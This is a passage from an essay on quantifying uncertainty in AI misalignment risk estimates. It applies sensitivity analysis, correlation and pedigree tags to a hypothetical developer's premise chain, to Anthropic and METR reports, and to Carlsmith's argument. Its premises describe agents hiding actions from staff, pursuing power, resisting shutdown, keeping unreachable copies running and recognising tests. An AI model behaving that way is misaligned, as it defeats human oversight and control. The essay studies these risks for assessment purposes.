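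For most decisions the mean is the right figure. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should bet as though it were about 0.5%, not 0.1%, which is the median of a lognormal distribution with those two values equally far from it on a log scale. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, make a related point about diagnosis. Suppose one system always gives a disease a probability of 0.7, while another gives it 1.0 in half of cases and 0.4 in the other half. Over many similar patients, the two systems give the correct diagnosis the same average probability. Uncertainty about a probability affects such an average only if it changes the expected probability.

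However, the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that nobody can check, whereas the median hardly depends on it.

The product of the central values falls between the two because the developer didn't choose its central values as lognormal medians. For example, it set P3 to 0.2 by averaging three best guesses, but the middle of P3's range on a logarithmic scale is 0.11. The shortcut uses only the ends of each range. The developer should say which figure it is reporting, because a reader who compares one company's median with another's mean could see a difference of more than threefold that has nothing to do with safety.

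### When the two judgments are wrong together

The calculation so far assumes that errors in P3 and P5 are independent, which could easily be false. If the agents are more capable than the developer thinks, they may be more likely both to have lasting aims and to resist being shut down. An analyst who is pessimistic by temperament might also give both premises high values.

P5 is a conditional probability, so it already covers dependence between the events themselves. The dependence at issue here is between the developer's *uncertainties* about the two probabilities. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two and shows that dependence between uncertainties can change the result as much as dependence between events.

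Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of P3 and P5, where 0 means none and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The squared width of the range for the estimate becomes

L3² + L5² + 2ρ × L3 × L5

The median stays at 0.063%, but the range widens as ρ rises.

| Correlation | 90% range for the estimate | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047% to 0.84% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0026% to 1.5% | 7.5% |
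| 1 | 0.0016% to 2.4% | 11% |

Suppose the developer won't deploy the agents if the 95th percentile of its estimate, the top of the 90% range, exceeds 1%. When only one premise varies at a time, the 95th percentile stays below 1%, so the deployment would pass. It would also pass if both premises varied independently. If they were fully correlated, the 95th percentile would be 2.4% and the deployment would fail. A correlation of about 0.14 is enough to cross the threshold, and nobody could rule that out with a few hours' thought about P3 and P5.

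If we know nothing about how the two uncertainties are related, the 95th percentile could be as high as 4.9%. This is higher than under full correlation, because less regular patterns of dependence can put more of the high products into the top 5%. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues remark on how wide the bounds become without an assumption about dependence, which shows how strong the assumption of independence is.

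Assuming too little dependence proved costly in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper on sensitivity auditing describes securities that bundled as many as two thousand mortgages. Analysts priced them using a formula with a correlation estimated from a short period when the housing market was rising. Joint defaults looked very unlikely in the model, and the formula lost its predictive power when the housing bubble burst.

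The developer has no data from which to estimate the correlation between P3 and P5. It could ask each expert for both probabilities and see whether those who give a high P3 also give a high P5, but three or four experts are too few to show much. It would do better to make the common cause explicit, as in the earlier example of agents that can alter the logs, and estimate P3 and P5 separately for agents of ordinary capability and agents of unexpectedly high capability. If it can't agree on those figures, it should at least publish the results for correlations of both 0 and 1.

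### When logarithms break down

The shortcut can produce probabilities above 1, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. With the ranges above, it gives P3 a 1.6% chance of being above 1 and P5 a 1.3% chance. These impossible values barely affect the median, but they can badly distort the mean. At full correlation the lognormal mean is 0.74%, and more than half of it comes from cases in which at least one premise is above 1.

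The remedy is to put the bell curve on the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the logarithm of the probability. Henrion and colleagues do this when adding random errors to probabilities, because it keeps every value between 0 and 1 and treats both ends of the scale alike. It also reflects the fact that an error of 0.1 matters much more for a probability of 0.1 than for one of 0.5.

For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost equal, so plain logarithms will usually do if the whole range lies below about 0.2. A range that comes close to 1 needs log-odds. For a premise with a range of 0.5 to 0.99, the median is 0.70 with a lognormal distribution and 0.91 on the log-odds scale.

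P3 and P5 are borderline cases because their ranges begin near zero but reach 0.6 and 0.5. With log-odds and no correlation, the median estimate rises from 0.063% to about 0.10%, and the mean rises from 0.22% to 0.25%. At full correlation, the mean is 0.49% instead of 0.74%.

Switching to log-odds also changes the result under the deployment rule. If the premises are independent, the estimate now has a 5.3% chance of exceeding 1%, so its 95th percentile is just above the threshold. The developer passed its own test under independence only because it put the bell curve on one scale rather than the other, and no evidence favours either scale. It should treat a result this close to the threshold as undecided.

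### Tornado charts, simulations and Sobol indices

The developer can do everything in the first two tables with a pocket calculator. Three standard tools help when a model is larger or the shortcut doesn't apply.

A tornado chart shows how the output changes when one input is moved at a time. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics (2008)* describes how to draw one. The analyst calculates the output at each input's low and high values, draws a horizontal bar between the two results and sorts the bars with the longest on top. A vertical line marks the base estimate. In the running example, P5 would have the top bar, from 0.016% to 0.81%, followed by P3, P2, P4 and a barely visible bar for P1.

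The chart is a good way to show managers which premises matter, and colouring the bars by tag would make the role of judgment obvious. The developer should use a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, P5's bar extends more than four times as far above the base estimate as below it, although the low end is a tenfold change and the high end only fivefold. Because each bar varies only one premise, no chart of this kind could show the 2.4%.

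Monte Carlo simulation varies all the judged premises at once. The computer draws a random value for each judged premise from its distribution, multiplies the values together and by 0.081, and records the answer. After many thousands of repetitions, sorting the answers gives the median and the 90% range. The developer needs a simulation when it uses log-odds, when experts' opinions form an irregular distribution, or when premises share a common cause. Murray and colleagues simulate their models with beta distributions, which also stay between 0 and 1. Benford and colleagues call Monte Carlo the most practical way to do a fully probabilistic assessment. They warn that it requires assumptions about how the inputs depend on one another, and that analysts often leave these assumptions out.

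A simulation shows how uncertain the estimate is, but not which inputs are responsible. In their 2017 review, Saltelli and colleagues call the first task uncertainty analysis and reserve the term sensitivity analysis for the second, and they complain that many researchers confuse the two. Monte Carlo filtering is a simple way to use a simulation to identify the responsible inputs, and Kozlova and Yeomans recommend it when the result depends on a threshold. The developer separates the runs where the estimate exceeds 1% from those where it doesn't and compares their inputs. With independent lognormal premises, the runs above 1% typically have P3 near 0.47 and P5 near 0.49. So the estimate usually exceeds 1% only when both premises are high, and good evidence that either is low would make that result much less likely.

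Sobol indices give the share of the variance in a model's output that comes from each input or group of inputs. They extend the variance-share formula to models that aren't simple products. A group has two indices. According to *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty (2025)*, the closed index includes the effect of each input in the group and of their interactions with one another, and the total index adds their interactions with inputs outside the group. When the group is a single input, according to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis (2024)*, the closed index is used to find the input that would most reduce uncertainty if it were known, and the total index is used to find inputs so unimportant that an analyst can fix them at any value.

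For the estimate itself, as opposed to its logarithm, the two judged premises have a closed index of 63% and a total index of 97%. Settling both judgments would be expected to reduce the variance by 63%, while settling the other three premises instead would be expected to reduce it by only 3%. The remaining 34% comes from multiplying the two groups together. The shortcut's 85% lies between the two indices because interactions disappear on a logarithmic scale. All three figures are correct, but the developer has to say which one it is quoting.

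A pure chain of independent premises rarely needs Sobol indices. They are more useful when a model has several routes to harm, or when some premises affect the result in more complicated ways. However, Kozlova and Yeomans note that the most widely used methods for estimating the indices can't handle dependent data. If P3 and P5 are correlated with each other but not with the other premises, the developer can still treat them as one group. To estimate their separate contributions, it could use Shapley effects, which *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables (2018)* recommends for dependent inputs because they always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

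### What happened when researchers blurred a model's probabilities

Even small errors in an expert's probabilities can reduce the accuracy of conclusions drawn from them. Pathfinder, a computer program from the 1980s and 1990s, diagnosed diseases of the lymph nodes using probabilities supplied by an expert. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013, first presented in 1990), Ng and Abramson tested the program on 60 cases with known diagnoses. With the expert's own probabilities, it got 98.3% right. They then added random errors to all the conditional probabilities at once. Accuracy fell to 90% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.005, and to 61% when the standard deviation was 0.1.

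A year later Ng and Abramson corrected this result. They had originally also altered probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which stood for certainties, such as that a disease never causes a particular symptom. In the follow-up they left those alone and added the errors to the log-odds of the rest. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% for errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and was 90% at 0.25.

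The two studies' errors differed in size. An error of 0.25 would have moved a probability of 0.5 to 0.75 in the first study, but on the follow-up's log-odds scale it moves that probability only to 0.56. On that scale, the developer's uncertainty about P3 and P5 has a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4, more than five times the largest bell-curve error that Ng and Abramson tried. Henrion and colleagues tested much larger errors than that on networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases and also found only modest harm.

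Even so, these results give little reassurance about premise chains. A diagnostic program combines many symptoms, so the others can outweigh a mistake about one, and it only has to give the correct disease the highest probability. Once enough test results are in, that probability is often so close to 1 that moderate errors can't change the answer. But if P5 in a premise chain is five times too low, so is the final estimate. The closest match to a premise chain in Pathfinder was hairy cell leukaemia, which is diagnosed entirely from the presence of hairy cells. Ng and Abramson found that errors in the probabilities for that one symptom made the program much worse at detecting the disease.

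Henrion and colleagues themselves caution that models used for prediction may be more sensitive than models used for diagnosis. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) prove limits on how much changing a probability in a network can change an answer. They also describe realistic cases in which a small change has a large effect, contrary to the common belief that small differences never matter much.

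### Does the calculation only repeat the ranges?

A sceptic could fairly call this calculation circular. In a pure product, the premise with the widest range on a logarithmic scale always contributes the most variance. The developer gave P3 and P5 the widest ranges, so they account for most of it. The ranges for judged premises are also judgments, and so is the 85%. An analyst who wanted opinion to look unimportant could narrow those ranges. In their 2017 review, Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer and suggest that some modellers are tempted to do this because an honest analysis may give an inconveniently wide result.

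The sceptic is right that anyone can rank the premises by dividing the high end of each range by the low end. The calculation adds only one thing to this ranking, a safeguard against comparing ranges by eye. A range of 0.4 to 0.9 looks much wider than one of 0.001 to 0.02, but the first changes the estimate by a factor of 2.25 and the second by a factor of 20.

The size of the combined effect is harder to see. Few people who looked at the ranges for P3 and P5 would guess that the estimate could run from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 120 even if the two are independent. The developer can also see whether a decision depends on its judgments. If its threshold were 5% instead of 1%, no combination of values for P3 and P5 within their ranges would reach it, so two colleagues who disagreed about both could still agree to deploy. (They would still have to consider the other premises, since all five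 at their highest give 8.5%.)

The ranges are themselves judgments, so the developer can change them and check whether its conclusion still holds. Extending P2's range down to 0.03, to address the earlier objection, reduces the judged share of the variance from 85% to 72%. For that share to fall to half, the developer would have to know P3 well enough to narrow its range to a factor of about 4 between bottom and top, and P5 well enough to narrow its range to a factor of about 5. The current factors are 30 and 50, so the conclusion that judgment accounts for most of the variance doesn't depend on their exact values.

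*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions (2018)* applies a similar test to a climate model by the economist William Nordhaus. It compares the importance of the model's inputs under nineteen sets of assumptions about their distributions. Climate sensitivity was the most important input for warming by 2100, both on average across the nineteen sets and under Nordhaus's original assumptions. Such a test can't show that any of the distributions is right, but the developer shouldn't rely on a ranking that changes whenever someone adjusts a range slightly.

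### Models with more than one route

The circularity objection is much weaker when a model adds several routes together, because the width of a premise's range no longer determines how much the premise matters. The developer's second route, in which staff gradually hand over critical systems, has a probability of 0.1%. If the two routes are independent, the total is about 0.26%.

Suppose the last premise of the second route has a central value of 0.02 and a range of 0.002 to 0.1, which is as wide in relative terms as P5's. Varying P5 across its range moves the total from 0.12% to 0.91%, nearly an eightfold change. Varying the other premise moves it from 0.17% to 0.66%, a less than fourfold change. P5 has the larger effect because its route contributes more to the total.

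The second route also sets a minimum for the total risk. With its three premises fixed, the total is 0.1% at the lowest values of P3 and P5 and 2.5% at the highest, so the 1,500-fold span shrinks to about 25-fold. This happens because the second route doesn't involve scheming, and its risk remains even under complete optimism about scheming agents. The developer hasn't learned anything more about P3 or P5. The second route's premises are also judged, so a full test of the judged premises has to vary them too. If its last premise fell to 0.002, the minimum would drop to about 0.01%.

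When routes share a premise, the analyst has to draw one value for it and use that value in every route. Reliability engineers often face this problem. An example in *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy (2024)* adds ten products of three factors each, built from seven inputs. Some inputs appear in five products and one appears in only two, so giving them ranges of equal width wouldn't generally make them equally important. In the developer's case, a single doubt about whether staff can run the company's systems without the agents could affect both routes. If so, treating the routes as independent would understate how far one mistaken judgment could move the total.

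## Using the result to choose evidence, update tags and report

About 85% of the uncertainty in the developer's estimate comes from the two premises that rest on judgment, P3 (a lasting aim of gaining power) and P5 (irreversible loss of control). The developer still has to decide which of them to study, how long the answer will stay valid and what to publish.

### Plotting support against influence

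Users of NUSAP decide what to study by drawing a diagnostic diagram. Each input is a point on the diagram, placed higher if it influences the result more and further right if its support is weaker. The inputs at the top right need attention first.

Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, drew such a diagram for TIMER, an energy model with 300 input variables. They varied the inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values and found that projected carbon dioxide emissions were sensitive to about a third of them. Nineteen experts then met to score the support for 39 of the variables. Three fell near the top right corner of the diagram: structural change in the economy, population, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves by itself.

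Choosing which evidence to gather requires knowing both how well each input is supported and how much the result depends on it. A guess does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. An influential input with strong support may still be uncertain because the world itself varies, in which case more research won't reduce the uncertainty.

For the running example, each strength below is a premise's pedigree score out of 1, and each influence is a premise's share of the variance when all five premises vary.

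| Premise | Strength of support | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| P5: irreversible loss of control | 0.13 | 49% |
| P3: a lasting aim of gaining power | 0.19 | 37% |
| P2: the agents hide an action | 0.44 | 10% |
| P4: the developer fails to stop it in time | 0.38 | 5% |
| P1: consequential unauthorised action | 0.81 | 0.04% |

P5 and P3 belong at the top right of the diagram, and no other premise is close to them. The developer shouldn't treat the difference between 0.13 and 0.19 as meaningful. In the TIMER study, most of the average strengths fell between 0.3 and 0.6, too close together to separate the variables well. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also warn that the "danger zone" has no sharp boundary and that no part of the diagram is strictly safe. PBL's guidance allows anything from a back-of-the-envelope sketch to a full workshop, and a sketch is enough for five premises.

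### Which study to run

Suppose that a good study could narrow either judged premise to a four-fold range, such as 0.05 to 0.2. At present the top of the 90% range for the estimate is 178 times the bottom when only the judged premises vary. Narrowing P5 would reduce that to

exp(√(11.57 + ln(4)²)) ≈ 39

and narrowing P3 would reduce it to

exp(√(15.30 + ln(4)²)) ≈ 63

so P5 looks like the better choice.

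But a narrower range is useful to the developer only if it could change the decision. With independent lognormal premises, the 95th percentile of the estimate is 0.84%, under the developer's 1% limit, so it would deploy. A study of P5 would reverse this if the new four-fold range were centred above about 0.18, which has a 20% chance on the developer's present beliefs. A study of P3 would reverse it if the new range were centred above about 0.22, which has a 23% chance. The two studies are therefore about equally likely to change the decision. Narrowing P3 leaves more uncertainty, so a smaller upward shift in P3 is enough to push the 95th percentile over the limit.

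If the limit were 5%, neither study would be worth much, because even the highest values of both premises give only 2.4%.

The remaining consideration is feasibility, which favours P3. Choosing a question because it is easy to study is a known mistake, which the Dutch call lampposting. Saltelli and colleagues pass on the complaint that the uncertainties people examine most carefully are usually the least relevant. Running more simulations for P2 would be lampposting, because the whole estimate spans a 275-fold range when everything varies, and even perfect knowledge of P2 would only cut that to 205-fold. P3 is a defensible choice because it is influential as well as feasible.

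### Evidence that could change a tag

To move P3 from judged to extrapolated, the developer could train copies of the model to have a hidden aim and test whether a team that doesn't know the aim can find it. Researchers call such copies model organisms. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists exercises with them among its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose that a detection method finds 80% of the planted aims and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. The developer applies it to 100 simulated years in which the agents hid an action. (Collecting those would take about 330 simulated years, since the agents hide something in only 30% of them.) The method flags 20. If p is the true share with a lasting aim, then

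0.20 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.14

Sampling error in the 20 flags gives a range for p of about 0.06 to 0.25, roughly the four-fold range the developer hoped for. But the method was calibrated on planted aims. If natural aims are only half as easy to find, the same 20 flags imply that p is 0.33. A range of 0.05 to 0.4 would better reflect this uncertainty, and would make the range for the estimate 84-fold instead of 63-fold. The study is still useful, but less so than the first calculation suggested.

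Part of P5 might also become extrapolated. The developer could split it into the claim that agents keep a copy running where staff can't reach it (0.25) and the claim that, given this, nobody ever regains control (0.4). Shutdown drills with agents that resist would provide evidence about the first claim, but no drill can show that people will never regain control, because that claim covers all later time.

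Other premises can't be tested before deployment. Nobody can safely find out what an agent does with a real opportunity to take control, because offering one creates the danger, and an agent may recognize a fake. One company's laboratory also can't reproduce thousands of agents from different companies affecting one another over months. Such premises stay judged however much is spent on testing, so the money may be better spent on lowering the probability itself. For example, the developer could run the agents only on machines staff can physically switch off, which doesn't require settling any argument about P5.

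### When evidence wears out

A premise can also lose its tag, and the change is easy to miss because the conclusion may stay the same. For example, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report rates the risk of catastrophe as "very low" because Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in AI or other key fields.

The evaluations had largely stopped supporting that claim. On one internal suite of AI research tasks the model was at or near saturation, scoring too close to the maximum for the tasks to show what it couldn't do. On another it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6. Scores below that threshold, which the suite's designer had set by judgment, were meant to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The main remaining support was a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could make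 the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. The premise, which evaluations had once supported, therefore now counted as "judged" in this report's terms.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who at first gave an answer other than the lowest, which could push answers towards lower risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it was a main input for ruling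 the capability out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR suggests easy repairs, including an option for "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage, a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. With these changes, the premise would still have been judged rather than extrapolated, but a judged premise with a range of 0 to 0.05 is far more useful than one with a range of 0 to 0.5.

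METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. The second piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A reader who sees only the bottom line can't tell when a correct conclusion has inadequate support.

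METR also identified two premises that Anthropic had used in the report without defending them. The first was that AI research is an early proxy for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but needed an argument. The second was that the absence of *full* automation is enough for low risk. METR disagreed, because AI systems could still speed up progress enormously if they did all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the direction.

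By November there was better evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold with two conditions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible link between the speed-up and AI. The two conditions deserve different tags. On the rate, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A claim about overall progress can be extrapolated from those scores. Staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. An individual's output isn't the same as a company's pace, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows how misleading it would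 be to use the survey answer as the rate.

The link to AI is harder to tag. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80%, so a public report should tag it as judged and note that METR has seen more evidence than they have.

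### When a tag expires

Anthropic expects to publish its risk reports every three to six months, and it promised in February to write a more comprehensive one if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the capability. Updating tags only on a fixed schedule would be too slow. The company finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026, so a six-month tag could outlast all three. A report can instead state in advance which models its conclusion covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied that report's conclusion to future models within a specified scope.

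The developer could adopt these rules, under which a tag expires as soon as any one of them applies:

- A new or substantially retrained model replaces the one that produced the evidence.
- The agents get wider permissions, or the monitoring changes.
- The evaluation saturates, or the model passes the score that was supposed to rule the behaviour out.
- Someone finds that the model recognises the test, or that the logs are incomplete.
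- Six months have passed.

An expired tag drops one level until somebody renews it. A measured premise becomes extrapolated, if the developer can defend a transfer assumption from the old setting to the new one, and an extrapolated premise becomes judged. A premise shouldn't move up a level just because nobody has questioned it lately. If the developer brings in a new model, P1 drops to extrapolated, and P2 and P4 drop to judged. The judgment-only range then widens from 178-fold to 275-fold even if the developer leaves every number unchanged, though the developer should widen the ranges as well. Repeating the simulations and exercises with the new model would restore the tags on P2 and P4, and a year of the new model's logs would restore P1's.

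### What to put in the report

The table below has one row for each premise of the published estimate. The effect is how much the final estimate of 0.162% changes when the row's premise alone moves from the bottom of its range to the top.

| Premise | Tag | Source | Central value | Range | Effect on the estimate | Dependence assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: unauthorised action | Measured | Logs of 100 deployments | 0.9 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.15% to 0.17% | Independent of the others |
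| P2: the agents hide one | Extrapolated | 100 simulated years, August 2026 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.054% to 0.32% | Independent, though P4 would share any error from weak elicitation |
| P3: a lasting aim of gaining power | Judged | Three researchers, September 2026 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.6 | 0.016% to 0.49% | May be wrong together with P5 |
| P4: not stopped in time | Extrapolated | 40 exercises, June 2026 | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.081% to 0.27% | As for P2 |
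| P5: irreversible loss of control | Judged | One written argument, September 2026 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.016% to 0.81% | May be wrong together with P3 |

The table follows a short statement that someone could quote without misleading anyone. The developer might write that its median estimate is about 1 in 1,600 and covers only agents that hide their actions and seek power. It might add that its two judgments alone could put the risk anywhere from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 120 if their errors are independent, or as high as 1 in 41 if both are wrong in the same direction. Below the table, the report lists any disputed tags, such as the second tagger's view of P4, and the date or event on which each tag expires.

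A developer that publishes all this risks having readers reject its estimate. Saltelli and colleagues describe analysts who listed the 30 calculation steps and assumptions in their analysis of the costs of a large nuclear accident. When the analysts showed stakeholders the list, many rejected the model as a policy tool because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. Readers who reject a model after seeing its assumptions have learned something true about it, even if a company might see their reaction as a reason to publish less.

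### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has long reported both how probable something is and how good the evidence is, using a separate scale for each. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90% to 100%, "likely" 66% to 100%, "unlikely" 0% to 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. The IPCC generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. If the developer followed that rule, it couldn't publish a probability for P3 or P5.

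Readers often misunderstand probability terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they conveyed. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words helped. Even IPCC authors don't keep the likelihood and confidence scales entirely separate. Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed them and found that they gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence".

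Words would also serve the developer badly because its whole judgment-only range lies within "exceptionally unlikely". Adding "low confidence" might lead one reader to dismiss the risk and another to assume it must be much higher. Readers are less likely to misread numbers with tags, though these are less elegant.

Anthropic's February report rates risks in words but doesn't publish a scale for them. It rates automated research as "very low", sabotage as "very low but not negligible", and novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic includes uncertainty only in the weapons rating, but it also says it has "low confidence" in its estimate of how fast its models are improving, which is part of the evidence on automated research. A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, or how much the company would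 revise its rating if it turned out to be wrong.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis beyond the model to who built it and why. Saltelli and colleagues set out seven rules for it, and each suggests a question an outsider could ask about a misalignment estimate.

1. Does the number matter to the decision? If the company would have deployed its agents at ten times the risk, the calculation is there to impress people.
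2. Which premises are missing from the table? Look for claims that the argument needs but that have no row, like the proxy between AI research and other fields.
3. Are the ranges wide enough to believe? Edward Leamer calls a conclusion sturdy only if the assumptions vary widely enough to be credible and the answers still stay close enough to be useful.
4. Did the analysts look for the most damaging premise themselves? A critic who finds it first will do more harm to their case than they would have done by admitting it.
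5. Can an outsider repeat the calculation? *The fallacy of evidence based policy* recalls the claim by two Harvard economists that growth suffers once public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Researchers at another university reanalysed the work and found a coding error, but by then governments had used the claim to defend austerity.
6. Is it the right calculation? A careful estimate of scheming by agents says nothing about a company that slowly forgets how to work without them.
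7. Did the analysts vary all the judged premises at once, across the whole chain?

The safety analysis for the proposed radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows that both the ranges and the choice of calculation can be wrong. The model had 286 sub-models, and the analysts assumed that water seeped down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators later found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, so water must have been travelling at around three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The analysts had treated the rock as uniform when it had cracks, and varying the seepage rate within its range could not have revealed that error.

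### Signs of abuse

The easiest abuse is to narrow the ranges after seeing the result. Suppose the developer learns that its 95th percentile would be 2.4% if P3 and P5 were fully correlated, which is over its 1% limit. It then decides that the tops of both ranges were too pessimistic, and lowers P3's from 0.6 to 0.4 and P5's from 0.5 to 0.3. Each change looks modest, and someone could give a sensible reason for it. The 95th percentile falls from 0.84% to 0.38% with independent errors, and from 2.4% to 0.97% with full correlation. The deployment now passes in both cases, although the developer has no new evidence. To prevent this, the developer should date and store the ranges before anyone runs the calculation, then publish the original and revised ranges with a reason for every change.

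Leaving out a judged premise is harder to spot. The developer could declare that P5 is fixed by its definition of loss of control and vary only P3, which would keep the estimate below 0.5%. An auditor can catch this by checking whether the calculation varies every premise the table tags as judged. If the premise is missing from the table, the auditor has to read the argument and work out what must be true for the conclusion to follow.

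People may also mistake a narrow range for a low risk. If a company's judgments moved its estimate only from 7.5% to 8.5%, it could truthfully say that opinion makes almost no difference to its result, yet its risk would be far higher than the developer's.

Exaggerating uncertainty can be just as convenient. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies' long fight to cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and a US industry campaign that stressed uncertainty to hold off stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. An AI company that wanted to avoid a costly safeguard could point to the 85% and argue that nobody should act on guesswork. But the same uncertainty means the risk could be much higher than the central estimate.

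## Carlsmith's six-premise argument, tagged and varied

Carlsmith's chain is a harder test of the practice than the running example, because more than a dozen people have already disputed its numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. Carlsmith worries about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately how gaining power would help those plans.

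Each premise below takes the earlier ones as given.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 0.65 |
| Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 0.80 |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be "much harder" to develop APS systems that wouldn't seek power in misaligned ways than ones that would, but look "superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 0.40 |
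| High-impact failure | Some deployed APS systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for example by together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| Disempowerment | Some of this will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 0.40 |
| Catastrophe | "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 0.95 |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

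or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% without saying in the report which premises had changed. Timelines and Incentives can't account for the whole increase, because setting both to 1 gives only 9.9%. He must also have raised a later premise or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

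He warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He had put the low end at 0.1% in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also tried a version with three premises (0.65, 0.35 and 0.20), which comes to 4.6%. This is some evidence that his six-premise estimate does not commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but he admitted that he had become used to thinking in six steps.

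### The tags in 2021 and in December 2026

In Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, all six premises rested on judgment. Even the 0.65 for Timelines came mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. Varying only the judgment-based premises would have meant varying all of them, so the tags would have added nothing to an ordinary uncertainty analysis.

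| Premise | Tag in 2021 | Tag in December 2026 | What the 2026 tag rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Judged | Extrapolated | Performance of existing systems |
| Incentives | Judged | Extrapolated | Companies already build and sell agents |
| Alignment difficulty | Judged | Judged | Tests of current models, which barely constrain the comparison |
| High-impact failure | Judged | Judged | Incidents far below the threshold |
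| Disempowerment | Judged | Judged | Argument |
| Catastrophe | Judged | Judged | Argument, mostly ethical |

By December 2026 the leading AI systems outperformed the best humans at some research tasks, and companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks. The evidence for strategic awareness is thinner. Tests show that many models know a lot about their own situation, but that isn't quite the same as understanding how power would affect their plans. The Timelines premise is therefore tagged "extrapolated", on the assumption that what models understand in tests also informs their plans in real use. Someone who thinks today's best systems already meet all three conditions could tag the premise "measured" and set its probability to 1.

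Carlsmith's main doubt about the Incentives premise was whether planning and strategic awareness would be useful. He thought collections of specialised systems might do most tasks instead. Demand for agents has largely resolved this doubt, although an agent bought to write software may not need much strategic awareness.

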